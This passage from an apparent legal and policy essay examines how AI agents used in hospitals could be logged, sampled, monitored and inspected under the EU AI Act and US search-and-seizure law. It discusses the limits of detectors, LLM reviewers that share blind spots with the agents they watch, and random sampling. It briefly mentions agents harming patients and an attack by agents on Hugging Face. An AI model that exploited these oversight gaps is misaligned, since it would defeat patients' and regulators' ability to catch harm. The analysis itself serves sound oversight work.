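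These requirements suit software that fails visibly. In the lisinopril case, nothing visibly failed. The database replied, the automatic check passed, the pharmacy accepted the order, and no doctor intervened. The renewal could look normal in a log built around error codes. The operation trigger should record the order itself, but the provider decides whether the entry includes the dose the database returned.

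Both standards were still unfinished in April 2026, according to Help Net Security. In July, the European Union cited the delay in standards as a reason for postponing the duties. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance, with a voluntary template, on the plan that Article 72 requires. If it publishes on the last day, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use the guidance. The amended Act now mentions "Agentic AI", but only in a list of codes showing which technologies an assessment body is competent to check.

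### When a hospital adapts a general-purpose agent

The duties are harder to assign when nobody sold the agent for a high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital might subscribe to a general-purpose office agent that the vendor runs on its own servers, using another company's language model. The hospital might then connect the agent to its patient records and instruct it to rank incoming emergency patients by urgency.

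Under Article 25(1)(c), the hospital has become the provider because it changed the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that made it high-risk. The vendor is no longer the provider of that system. The full wording is in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the amended text. The hospital is also the deployer, so it has every duty in the table, including reporting to the authority if a patient dies. If the hospital had bought an agent sold for this purpose and followed the instructions, the vendor would have remained the provider.

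The vendor normally has to help by sharing technical documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing. But it has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system, which it can do in its standard terms. The hospital might still rely on Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between a high-risk system's provider and the suppliers of its models and tools. The vendor would reply that it never agreed to be such a supplier. The Act doesn't clearly settle this, so the hospital would be wise to resolve the question before an accident happens.

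The log is likely to be in three places. The hospital's records system shows which files the agent opened, the vendor's servers hold the agent's steps and tool calls, and the model company may keep a copy of each request. Articles 19 and 26 oblige the hospital to keep only the logs "under its control", which may cover only those in its own records system. If the vendor deletes its logs after 30 days, the hospital may still have met its duty, but nobody could reconstruct a ranking from two months earlier.

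Article 12 has no such exception for logs outside the provider's control. As the provider, the hospital must have a system that can record the relevant events, so it should get a contractual right to export the vendor's logs before using the agent with patients. Without that right, the hospital shouldn't use the agent for triage.

Whether the Act requires logs can depend on the agent's task. An agent that only books meeting rooms isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require logs for it. An agent that moves morphine doses, as Ana's did, would probably be a medical device. EU device law exempts from outside assessment some devices that hospitals make for their own patients, and a device that needs no such assessment isn't high-risk under Annex I. A hospital that built its own dosing agent might therefore have no logging duty under the Act, even though the agent could do more harm than many agents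 the duty covers.

### The position in the United States

No general US federal law requires companies to log what their AI agents do. Federal duties depend on the sector and usually on the type of record. HIPAA's rule on recording activity applies whether a nurse or an AI agent opens a patient's file, but it doesn't require a record of why the agent chose a dose.

Some of these rules are stricter than Article 12. Under 21 CFR Part 11, drug manufacturers and others that keep FDA-required records electronically must generally keep a secure, time-stamped record of changes, and a change must not obscure the earlier entry. If an agent corrected a batch record in a drug factory, the original figure would have to remain readable. Doctronic's duty to log every decision point comes from its contract with Utah, so a company offering the same service without such a contract could log much less.

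## The regulator's power to inspect, and its legal limits

A law that requires a company to keep a log doesn't automatically let officials inspect it on demand. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people from unreasonable searches. If a company refuses an inspection, the inspector normally needs a warrant, or at least an order that the company can challenge before it faces a penalty. The main exception is for closely regulated industries, where regulation is so extensive that some inspections without a warrant are reasonable. How easily a regulator can inspect an AI agent's log therefore depends partly on the industry where the agent is used.

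### Why a company has any protection

Some of the reasons for protecting Ana, the nurse in the morphine example, don't apply to the hospital that employs her, because a hospital can't feel humiliated. But its offices hold trade secrets and other people's papers, and an official who could inspect anyone at any time might use that power to punish a critic. In See v. City of Seattle (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with a warehouse owner whom the city had prosecuted for refusing to let a fire inspector in without a warrant.

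A warrant for a routine inspection is easier to get than one for a criminal search. In Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc. (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm without the owner's consent. They could get one without evidence of a violation by showing a judge that they had chosen the firm under a neutral plan for spreading inspections across industries and areas.

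Owners of heavily regulated businesses have less protection against warrantless inspection because they know to expect inspections when they enter the trade. The Supreme Court developed this idea in cases about liquor, guns and mines. In Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States (1970), federal agents forced open a caterer's locked liquor storeroom. The Court recognised that governments had long supervised the liquor trade, but ruled against the search because the statute made it an offence to refuse entry and didn't authorise agents to break in. In United States v. Biswell (1972), it upheld an inspection of a pawnbroker federally licensed to sell guns, although federal gun regulation had a much shorter history than liquor regulation.

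The workplace safety law in Barlow's covered businesses throughout interstate commerce, and the Court refused to treat them all as closely regulated. In Donovan v. Dewey (1981), it upheld warrantless inspections of stone quarries under mine safety law. It added that the age of the regulation can't be the only test, because otherwise inspectors could never enter a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. A lawyer defending unannounced inspections of AI companies would probably start with that remark.

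This reasoning is somewhat circular. If protection depends on what owners expect, a legislature could remove it simply by announcing that inspectors will come.

### The Brooklyn junkyard

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). At about noon on 17 November 1982, police officers entered a Brooklyn junkyard where Joseph Burger dismantled cars and sold the parts. New York law required him to register, to list the vehicles and parts he handled in a "police book", and to let officers examine the book and his stock during business hours. Burger told the officers he had neither a registration nor a book. They copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts, checked them against a police computer and found that some were stolen. Prosecutors charged him with possessing stolen property and operating without registration.

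New York's highest court ruled for Burger. It thought the law simply gave police an easy way to look for evidence of crime. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It considered vehicle dismantling a new branch of the junk trade, which New York had regulated for at least 140 years, and so a closely regulated business. Even in such a business, an inspection without a warrant is reasonable only if it meets three criteria:

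1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry. New York had a serious problem with car theft, with over 130,000 cars reported stolen in 1976.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work. Stolen parts can pass through a junkyard quickly, so the Court thought surprise was crucial.
3. The law is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It has to tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it has to limit inspectors' discretion in time, place and scope.

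The Court also held that police officers could carry out the inspections, and that prosecutors could use evidence of other crimes that the inspections uncovered. This precedent is worrying for agent logs, because an inspector looking for dosing errors could pass Ana's messages to a prosecutor unless another law prevented it. The Fourth Amendment doesn't require safety investigations to be kept separate from punishment, as they are in aviation.

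Justice William Brennan accepted the general rule but thought the junkyard law fell far short of it. Dismantlers had to register, pay a fee, display their number, keep records and allow inspections, but no regulation covered their equipment, their hours or the condition of their premises. Counting the inspections as proof of close regulation would be "obvious bootstrapping", he wrote, and if these rules are enough, "few businesses will escape such a finding".

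Brennan also pointed out that the law set no minimum or maximum number of inspections and gave no guidance on which yards to choose. The state couldn't explain why the officers had picked Burger's. The majority replied that a fixed number wasn't essential if the law as a whole restrained inspectors. Brennan's argument seems stronger, because a law that lets officers choose any yard on any working day restrains them very little.

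### The hotel register

The U.S. Supreme Court gave Brennan's warning more weight in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle, room and method of payment, keep the record for 90 days, and show it to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

The Court struck down the demand for immediate access because the hotel had no chance to object first. An operator could refuse a search only by risking arrest, even if the police had searched the hotel ten times a day for three months without finding a violation. The Court required precompliance review, which means that a neutral decision-maker must be available to hear the objection before any penalty applies.

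This needn't slow inspectors down much. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without suspecting that the hotel has broken a rule. Most hotels will comply. If one objects, an administrative judge can review the demand, and an officer who reasonably suspects tampering can guard the register in the meantime. Inspectors can also get a warrant without telling the hotel, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

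The city argued that hotels were closely regulated anyway. The Court answered that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. It found that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare", and that ordinary rules on licences, taxes and clean sheets didn't make hotels closely regulated. The vote was five to four. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* notes that Justice Antonin Scalia and two colleagues would have treated hotels as closely regulated. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, thought the majority appeared to have restricted the earlier doctrine.

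No one in *Patel* challenged the duty to keep the register, and the ruling did not change it. The case would therefore pose little difficulty for a legislature that required hospitals to log their agents' actions, but it would pose a problem if the legislature also made it a crime to refuse an inspector who demanded the log on the spot.

### Truck logs and boat trackers

Two federal appeals courts have since considered rules requiring businesses to install electronic trackers. Truck drivers challenged the electronic logging devices that replaced their paper logs and lost in the Seventh Circuit's *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Ass'n v. United States Department of Transportation* (2016). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2017, according to Holland & Knight (2017). Charter boat captains in the Gulf of Mexico won their case in the Fifth Circuit's *Mexican Gulf Fishing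 Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023).

| | Trucks | Charter boats |
|---|---|---|
| What the device records | Time, mileage, driver and location at set moments, and hourly while driving | Location at least once an hour, every day of the year |
| Precision | Within about a mile | Exact GPS position |
| Personal trips | The drivers' hours of work are the target | Included |
| Authority | Congress ordered the devices | The agency relied on a general power to require "equipment" |
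| Evidence of false records | Drivers regularly falsified paper logs | The government could name no example |
| History | Federal rules on drivers' hours since 1935 | No evidence of inspections without a warrant |

The Seventh Circuit held that officials could inspect the data without a warrant because trucking was closely regulated and the inspection scheme was reasonable. It didn't decide whether use of the device was itself a search. The court also rejected the drivers' argument that the devices had to work without human input. A device that could automatically detect whether a driver in the sleeping berth was resting or doing paperwork might need constant video or a body monitor, which the judges called "breathtakingly invasive".

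In the boat case, the government argued that fishing was a closely regulated industry. The Fifth Circuit said courts must define the industry more narrowly. Charter boats carry six to eight passengers, often for sightseeing, and account for about 0.2% of the fish caught in the Gulf each year. The judges concluded that charter boats were not closely regulated, and thought the tracking rule "very likely" violated the Fourth Amendment.

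But they expressly left that question undecided. They set the rule aside because the fisheries statute didn't authorise it, and because the agency hadn't dealt properly with objections about privacy and cost. The tracker cost $3,000 plus $40 to $75 a month, for businesses that earned about $26,000 a year, and it largely duplicated reports the captains already filed. One of the three judges didn't join the discussion of closely regulated industries. The ruling is therefore weak constitutional precedent, although agencies have strong reason to heed it.

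The two decisions are easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest. The Fifth Circuit had already treated commercial trucking as closely regulated in 2001. Both courts rejected the argument that *Patel* limits closely regulated industries to dangerous ones, and treated danger as one factor among several. The Eighth Circuit seems to require danger, so the question isn't settled nationally.

For agent logs, the relevant difference between the truck device and the boat tracker is how closely the record fits its purpose. A log that runs while an agent changes medicines, and that replaces unreliable reports, resembles the truck device. A continuous feed of everything staff type to the agent, sent to the state in case it proves useful, would be closer to the boat tracker.

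An agency should also take staff's objections seriously while it writes the rule. In 2011, the Seventh Circuit threw out an earlier rule on electronic recorders in trucks because the agency had written only one sentence about preventing employers from using the recorders to harass drivers.

### An invented law for hospital agents

Suppose a US state passes a law covering private hospitals where an AI agent can change a patient's medicines. The law lets state health inspectors arrive at any hour without notice, log in to the agent's records and read whatever they choose, and it makes it a crime for a hospital to refuse.

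A court would first have to decide whether the hospital belongs to a closely regulated industry. Zadeh v. Robinson, a 2019 decision that the Fifth Circuit quotes in the boat case, suggests that it might not. Texas Medical Board investigators had gone to a doctor's office and demanded 16 patients' records immediately. The court held that this violated the Fourth Amendment because the doctor had no chance to object. It didn't consider medicine as a whole closely regulated, but thought that some parts of it, such as prescribing controlled drugs, might be.

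Hospitals have a weaker claim to privacy than doctors' offices because state officials already inspect many of them without notice. A court could still define the industry narrowly, as hospitals that use AI agents, and find no history of inspection. It could also distinguish between drugs, so that an agent that changes morphine doses falls inside the category and one that renews lisinopril falls outside it, although an error with either can put someone in hospital. No court has ruled on these questions.

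The invented law fails under *Patel* if the hospital isn't closely regulated, because it punishes refusal without allowing an objection. If the hospital is closely regulated, the law must still meet the *Burger* criteria.

The state could easily show a substantial interest, since dosing errors injure people, but it would have more trouble showing that surprise inspections are necessary. Los Angeles argued that hotels would falsify their registers if they had time to object, and the Court rejected this. The argument is even weaker if the hospital sends the state its log's final hash each day, because the state could detect any later rewriting.

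An unannounced visit would still help an inspector find an agent that somebody has run with its recorder off. The state could therefore defend an unannounced check that the recorder works more easily than an unannounced reading of what it recorded. This is an inference from the cases. Checking only the recorder would also spare staff and patients much of the intrusion.

The hypothetical law is clearly not an adequate substitute for a warrant, because it doesn't limit when inspectors may visit or which log entries they may read. A better draft might provide for four visits a year, chosen by a published random method, at times when the agent is running. Inspectors could read only entries about medicines from the past 90 days, with names hidden unless the inspectors recorded a reason for revealing them. The law could also bar inspectors from giving staff data to employers for use in disciplining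 staff.

The simplest fix would be to let the hospital object to a demand for the log before any penalty applies. That should satisfy *Patel* whether or not the hospital is closely regulated, and it would place little burden on the state if hospitals objected as rarely as the Court expected hotels to.

Governments can also obtain access by agreement. Utah's agreement with Doctronic includes logging and audits, and a company that doesn't want to be inspected can stay out of the trial. Federal law lets the government exclude a hospital from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, if the hospital refuses inspectors immediate access after a reasonable request. Few hospitals could afford exclusion, so their consent is not entirely free. It is still disputed how much privacy a government may require an organisation to give up in return for a licence or payment.

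Patients have less say than the hospital over whether a regulator sees their records. HIPAA allows hospitals to give patient records to health oversight agencies without the patient's consent. In Whalen v. Roe (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law that sent the state a copy of every prescription for certain dangerous drugs, including the patient's name, age and address. The Court noted that the state stored the data securely and punished officials who disclosed it. A state that collected agents' logs would be wise to offer at least as much protection, because a log can also include what the patient said.

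### When the target is the AI developer

Inspectors might instead go to the company that built the model the hospital uses. AI development is probably not a closely regulated industry in the United States today. To decide whether an industry is closely regulated, the Fifth Circuit considers its history of warrantless inspections, how extensively it is regulated, whether other states have similar rules, and the threat to the public if nobody regulates it. A developer has a strong defence on the first two factors, because officials have no tradition of inspecting AI laboratories without a warrant and a company doesn't need a federal licence to train a model.

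States have begun to regulate the most advanced AI models. Laws in California and New York mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that both laws refer to the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This wording and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face both help a regulator argue that the industry is dangerous. But the two states' reporting rules are far less extensive than mine safety law, which sets detailed standards and requires regular inspections.

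Congress could change this. The nuclear power remark in *Dewey* suggests that the courts wouldn't insist on decades of regulation if Congress licensed the largest developers, set technical standards for them and scheduled inspections. The law would have to define the industry carefully. A company that trains the most capable models might be closely regulated, while a clinic that adapts a small one for its appointment desk probably wouldn't be.

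Until then, an agency could still inspect a developer with a warrant or a subpoena if a statute gives it the power. The charter boat case shows the risk an agency takes when it reads a vague statute too broadly. Agencies have had even less room for such readings since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

A developer can also be a medical manufacturer. The FDA has statutory power to inspect factories that make drugs and medical devices, and in 1981 the Eighth Circuit upheld warrantless inspections of a drug company under this power. If the FDA treated a prescribing agent as a medical device, it could probably inspect the agent's records on the same basis. The company might keep much stronger protection from inspection for a general-purpose model that it also sells to law firms and schools. Storing the two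 products' logs separately would let an inspector examine the agent's logs without seeing those of the general-purpose model.

### Logs on another company's servers

The hospital in the invented law may not hold the whole log. If a software vendor stores the tool calls, the state could demand them from the vendor instead.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer couldn't use the Fourth Amendment to challenge subpoenas for his account records, because they belonged to the bank. By analogy, a hospital might be unable to stop a vendor from handing over the logs it holds. The vendor can object on its own behalf, as the hotels in *Patel* did, but it has less reason to when the logs are about the hospital's patients and staff.

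The Court limited this rule in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which required a warrant for several days of phone company records showing a person's movements. It stressed that such records reveal a great deal and that people hardly choose to create them. A patient could make a similar argument about an agent's log, particularly one that contains months of conversations about symptoms. It is unknown whether courts would accept the comparison. *Carpenter* concerned a criminal investigation, and a safety inspector who reads one patient's dose changes learns much less than a detective who can trace a person's movements around a city.

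Federal law on stored electronic communications may also restrict what a cloud company can give the government, depending on the service it provides. A hospital can avoid some of this uncertainty with a contract that requires the vendor to tell it about any official demand, where the law allows, and to give it time to object before complying.

A state health department may have no power to inspect the vendor, because its powers usually cover hospitals and the vendor may be a software company in another state. The department would often find it easier to require the hospital to export the log and then inspect the hospital's copy.

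### Trade secrets and "personal privacy"

Commercial sensitivity doesn't make a log immune from inspection, but it is a good reason to control what the regulator does with the log. A developer might object that system prompts, model versions and the order of tool calls reveal how its product works and could help a competitor.

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co. (1984), a pesticide maker challenged a law on the safety data it had to submit before selling its products. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property, but held that the government could require the data and disclose them if the company knew the terms when it applied. The government could owe compensation if it had promised confidentiality and broken that promise. A statute on agents' logs should therefore state clearly, before companies submit any, which parts the regulator may publish.

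Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority commit a crime, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public requests. State officials follow their own states' records laws, which may give this information less protection.

AT&T once tried to claim a broader kind of privacy. It had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, that it might have overcharged the government for work under a programme for schools and libraries. A trade association representing some of its competitors asked to see the investigation file. AT&T cited an exemption for law enforcement records whose release could invade "personal privacy", arguing that this covered companies because the law defines a "person" to include a corporation.

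In FCC v. AT&T Inc. (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that corporations don't have "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for law enforcement records. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an adjective doesn't always follow the meaning of its noun, and that "personal" ordinarily refers to human beings. The decision interprets only that exemption, so it doesn't remove a company's Fourth Amendment or trade secret protection. If a federal agency held the log from Ana's hospital in a law enforcement file, Ana and Mr Novak could have personal privacy in it under this exemption, but the hospital couldn't.

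### Self-incrimination and required records

A log may be the best evidence that a company broke the law. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court has denied this protection to corporations since 1906. In Braswell v. United States (1988), the Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him. Prosecutors can use the records' contents, but they can't tell a jury that he produced them.

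A doctor who runs her own practice is in a slightly different position, because she holds the records herself rather than through a corporation. She might argue that handing over her agent's log would amount to admitting that the log exists and is hers. The required records doctrine would probably defeat that argument. In Shapiro v. United States (1948), a fruit and vegetable wholesaler had to produce sales records that wartime price controls required him to keep, and prosecutors used them to convict him.

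Later cases limited the doctrine to records that serve a regulatory purpose, are of a kind the business customarily keeps, and have some public character. Lawmakers can't use it to make a group they already suspect of crime record its own offences. A general safety law on medical AI agents would probably meet these conditions, though no court has applied them to an agent's log.

The hospital can't use Ana's right to silence to withhold the log. But if an inspector asked her why she typed the 02:05 message, she could refuse to give an answer that might incriminate her.

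### Business premises under the European Convention

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, home and correspondence. European law has no fixed category of closely regulated industries, and courts ask whether an inspection had a clear legal basis, a legitimate aim and enough safeguards to be proportionate. In Niemietz v. Germany (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that a lawyer's office could count as part of his "home", but added that governments might have more freedom to intrude on business premises than on a house.

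Companies can rely on Article 8 too. In 1985, French competition officials investigating price-fixing raided 56 construction companies on the same day without a judge's permission and took several thousand documents. The European Court found in Société Colas Est v. France (2002) that the officials' powers were too broad and the safeguards too weak.

Inspectors don't always need a judge's permission in advance. In Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic (2014), the Court said that a thorough review by a judge afterwards could make up for the lack of it. The bakery company that had been raided won because there had been no such review. In Italgomme Pneumatici v. Italy (2025), the Court ruled against Italy because the law gave tax inspectors almost unlimited discretion over whom to inspect and what to examine. Brennan had raised much the same objection to New York's junkyard law.

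In Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway (2013), Norwegian tax officials demanded a copy of an entire server that three companies shared, although it also held employees' private emails. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the demand, partly because the companies had mixed their data together and partly because the officials sealed the copy until the companies' complaint had been decided and let the companies attend when it was opened. An inspector who needs one hospital's entries from a vendor's shared log of agent activity could use the same procedure.

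### Access under the AI Act

Under Article 21 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give a national authority access to the automatically generated logs under its control after a reasoned request. The authority has to explain the request but doesn't have to suspect a violation. Article 21 starts to apply on the same dates as the logging duties, which for providers of triage agents is December 2027.

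Under Article 74, market surveillance authorities can have full access to a provider's documentation and to the data it used to train and test the system, remotely if appropriate. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system complies, and only after other checks have proved insufficient. Officials must protect trade secrets and may request only the data they strictly need.

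The Act also applies the EU's general rules on product inspections, which allow officials to make unannounced visits and enter business premises. Article 74 extends these rules to deployers, so officials could inspect the hospital that uses a triage agent as well as the company that sold it. Each country decides whether its officials can act on their own authority or must ask a court first. Cruise left out of its written reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A provider that made a similar omission in a log requested under the Act could be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover.

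The Act gives the European Commission similar powers over developers of general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand documents and other information, evaluate a model, and request access to it, including its source code. These articles don't mention agents' logs, but logs probably count as "additional information" when the Commission needs them to assess a developer's compliance. The EU's courts have yet to decide how much of a log the Commission can demand, or what it must do to protect users whose conversations are in the log.

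## How much to record, review and inspect

Even a regulator with a clear legal right to an agent's log can learn only what the operator chose to record, and only if somebody has time to read it. How much to record and read should depend heavily on what the agent does, so it helps to compare two hypothetical agents at the same hospital. One books, moves and cancels appointments, and the other changes drug doses without approval, like the agent that rescheduled Mr Novak's morphine. Utah's trial doesn't go that far, because Doctronic's software may renew a prescription but not change it.

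### Three positions on recording

The most demanding position is that operators should record every consequential action in enough detail for authorised people to reconstruct and check the agent's decisions. The log would include inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning traces, including traces for plans the agent rejected. Pustozerova and colleagues take roughly this view of what investigators need after an attack.

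This argument is persuasive for the dose agent. Mr Novak came to harm because the agent did not move his 06:00 dose, so a log of its changes alone would show one reasonable change and no mistake. Investigators would also need the chart as the agent read it. For the appointment agent, a full record would mostly list free slots that it looked at and did not choose. It would also hold extra copies of patients' stated reasons for needing a psychiatrist or a cancer specialist.

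Chan and colleagues would collect more information about agents whose work is riskier. A log might contain only summaries or a sample of the agent's actions, or, at the other extreme, a regulator might require a detailed record of everything. They don't say which of these options should be compulsory. The hospital might log only completed bookings, changes and cancellations for the appointment agent, but nearly everything for the dose agent.

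But someone has to judge the risk in advance, and small harms can add up unnoticed. Suppose the appointment agent tends to offer later slots to patients who need an interpreter. No single booking looks wrong, and the pattern appears only over several months. Chan and colleagues give a similar example, a hiring agent whose bias is hard to see in individual decisions, and warn that logs may have to outlast the agent. The hospital could keep monthly waiting times by language and delete the patients' names.

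Srikumar and Nguyen object that if a bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that onboard its new clients, the cost of keeping and processing the data would become impractical. They want companies to log only some steps and to monitor high-stakes agents most closely, and they complain that companies currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets. Their recommendation is close in practice to Chan and colleagues' position.

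Storage alone seems a weak reason to log less. Srikumar and Nguyen give no storage figures, but Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per event. At that rate, a million actions a day would take up about half a gigabyte. If each entry also held 100 kilobytes of context, an assumed figure, the total would be about 100 gigabytes a day. With entries that large, storage would be a noticeable expense for the appointment agent but a trivial one for a dose agent that acts 50 times a night. Checking and reading the log probably cost much more than storing it.

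### Recording, reading and disclosing

It is better to decide separately what to record, what to read and what to disclose, though people who argue about "monitoring" often treat these as one decision. Some of the mistakes are harder to undo than others. If a hospital doesn't record the chart that its agent read, nobody may be able to recover it. If nobody reads the log entry today, somebody can still read it next month, but the hospital can't take the entry back after giving it to an outsider.

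For the dose agent, this suggests recording almost everything, having software check all of it, letting people read a small part, and disclosing identifiable entries only for a stated reason. The appointment agent needs less of each.

Keeping full logs for a short time is a possible compromise. Chan and colleagues mention that Google's "no-logging" option for business customers kept logs for 72 hours. A hospital could keep the appointment agent's full context for three days and then reduce it to a list of bookings. Three days would be too short for the dose agent, because an injury like the lisinopril patient's can take longer to appear.

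Disclosure can also depend on a threshold. Chan and colleagues cite the US futures regulator, which collects identifiable information about traders above a certain volume so that it can combine their accounts at different brokers. A health regulator could similarly receive totals from every hospital and ask for identifiable entries only after an injury or an unusual error rate.

### What a random sample can find

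Suppose a fault affects a fraction p of an agent's actions. The chance that one randomly chosen action is free of the fault is 1 − p, and the chance that n such actions are all free of it is (1 − p)^n. The chance that a sample of n contains at least one faulty action is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the fault affects 1 action in 1,000, a sample of 100 actions has about a 10% chance of including an affected one. A sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. The fault rate here is illustrative, since nobody has published a reliable one for either kind of agent. Even 95% may be too low for drug doses. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), specialists in the safety of critical systems, point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that someone who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. They say critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence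 than everyday ones.

The formula shows that Utah's first phase can establish little about rare faults. Each group of drugs can advance after 250 prescriptions. A fault that affected 1 renewal in 1,000 would have only a 22% chance of appearing among those 250. If doctors found nothing wrong with any of them, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above about 1.2%, or 1 renewal in 84.

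The monthly samples planned for the last phase would also be slow to find rare faults. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month and doctors reviewed 10% of them, the top of the agreed range, they would need 30 months to review 3,000. The pilot was to run for 12 months, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, they need to read about 6,000 actions instead of 3,000. In Utah, reviewers didn't always agree on what counted as a mistake. When a doctor asked for more information instead of approving a renewal that the software had recommended, a second doctor looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that the second doctor usually disagreed with the first. Counting approval by either doctor raised the rate of agreement with the software from 91% to 97%. But a second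 doctor apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could raise that rate but not lower it. A fairer check would also give a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

The sample also has to be random, so that each action is an independent draw. A reviewer who checks 3,000 doses from one adult ward could miss a fault that affects only children. Sampling across all wards would fix this, but it can't reveal a fault introduced by next week's software update.

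Reviewing a sample of records afterwards works fairly well for the appointment agent, because staff can usually rebook a patient, but it doesn't help a patient who has already taken the wrong dose. The American College of Physicians objects for a similar reason to AI prescription renewals that no doctor reviews at the time, arguing that a refill request may be an important chance to spot a worsening condition or a complication of the drug. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A reviewer might not find this kind of fault in the log, because the agent may never have asked the question that would have revealed it.

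### What automatic detectors add and cost

Software can check every action instead of a sample, but it raises false alarms. In a hypothetical system that performs a million actions a day, 10 of them harmful, a detector that catches 99% of harmful actions (its sensitivity) would miss one about every ten days. If it also raised a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless actions, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day and about 10 real ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 would be real.

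If each alarm takes five minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 84 hours a day, which is work for ten or eleven people. This is still a better use of their time than random sampling, because they could read about 1,000 random actions a day but would find a harmful one only about once every 100 days.

The same detector would do much better if it checked only dose changes. The 200 hospitals in the earlier example make 10,000 dose changes a night between them, and 10 of those are wrong. The detector would again find about 10 mistakes, but it would raise only about 10 false alarms, so half the alarms would be real. This is a good reason to check dose changes separately from a million appointment messages.

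High false-alarm rates also wear out the people who review the alarms. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff of security operations centres, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes that software sort detected failures by severity, so that people don't have to classify each one. The software would rank a tenfold overdose above a duplicate reminder, for example. The proposal adapts a method that safety-critical industries use to list how a component can fail and how serious each failure would be.

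For some faults, a simple rule is better than a clever detector. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "guard" when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A guard is a separate, thoroughly tested check that runs while the main system works. For example, choosing a good morphine schedule is difficult, but checking that doses are at least four hours apart is easy. A guard with that rule would have caught Mr Novak's 06:00 dose.

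Rules can't cover every case, so a hospital might add another language model as a reviewer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that such monitors have the same reliability problems as the agents they supervise. The hospital should at least use a different model for the reviewer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reports that recent experiments have identified correlated failure among agents that share a model. If the agent misreads an unusual abbreviation on a chart, a reviewer built on the same model may well misread it too.

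Few measurements of the cost of monitoring exist. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for violations of its policies, once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and the expensive analysis only on the small share it flagged. But a check for forbidden content may cost much less than a check of whether a dose suits a patient's kidneys. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, co-written by staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, says that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

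Expert time is probably the largest expense. Healthesystems, a US pharmacy benefits company, reported in January that patients paid Doctronic a $4 service fee. At an assumed $120 an hour, two minutes of a doctor's time would use up the whole fee. Full review by doctors would be hard to sustain at that price, and Doctronic has a strong financial reason to reach the phases with less review.

There is also little evidence that detectors work on real agents. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tests a failure monitor only on public benchmarks, so a hospital should measure a detector's sensitivity on its own cases before relying on it. The paper notes that using a monitor on real logs would require data protection measures, including users' rights to access and delete their data.

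### A graded scheme

Partnership on AI suggests that the need for real-time checks depends on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do. It lists scheduling as low-stakes and work that affects someone's health as high-stakes. It also classes sending messages as irreversible, which matters even for scheduling appointments, because a patient who receives a mistaken cancellation may have gone away before the hospital corrects it.

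A hospital could decide how much to record and review based on the severity and reversibility of possible harm and the AI agent's autonomy. It could use the sensitivity of the personal data to decide who may read the log and how soon to delete it. It shouldn't combine all four factors into one score, because a log full of psychiatric histories would then score higher and the hospital would collect even more data.

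The table shows one possible version. The retention periods and sample sizes are starting points that a hospital would need to adjust as it learned how long it takes to discover its errors.

| | Grade 1: minor harm, easily undone | Grade 2: moderate harm, or small harms to many people | Grade 3: serious harm possible, a person approves each action | Grade 4: serious harm possible, the agent acts alone |
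|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Booking meeting rooms | Booking hospital appointments | Proposing dose changes to a doctor | Changing doses |
| Log | Completed actions and errors | Each booking, change and cancellation, with the request behind it | Every tool call and result, the proposal, and what the doctor saw | As grade 3, plus the full context and any reasoning trace |
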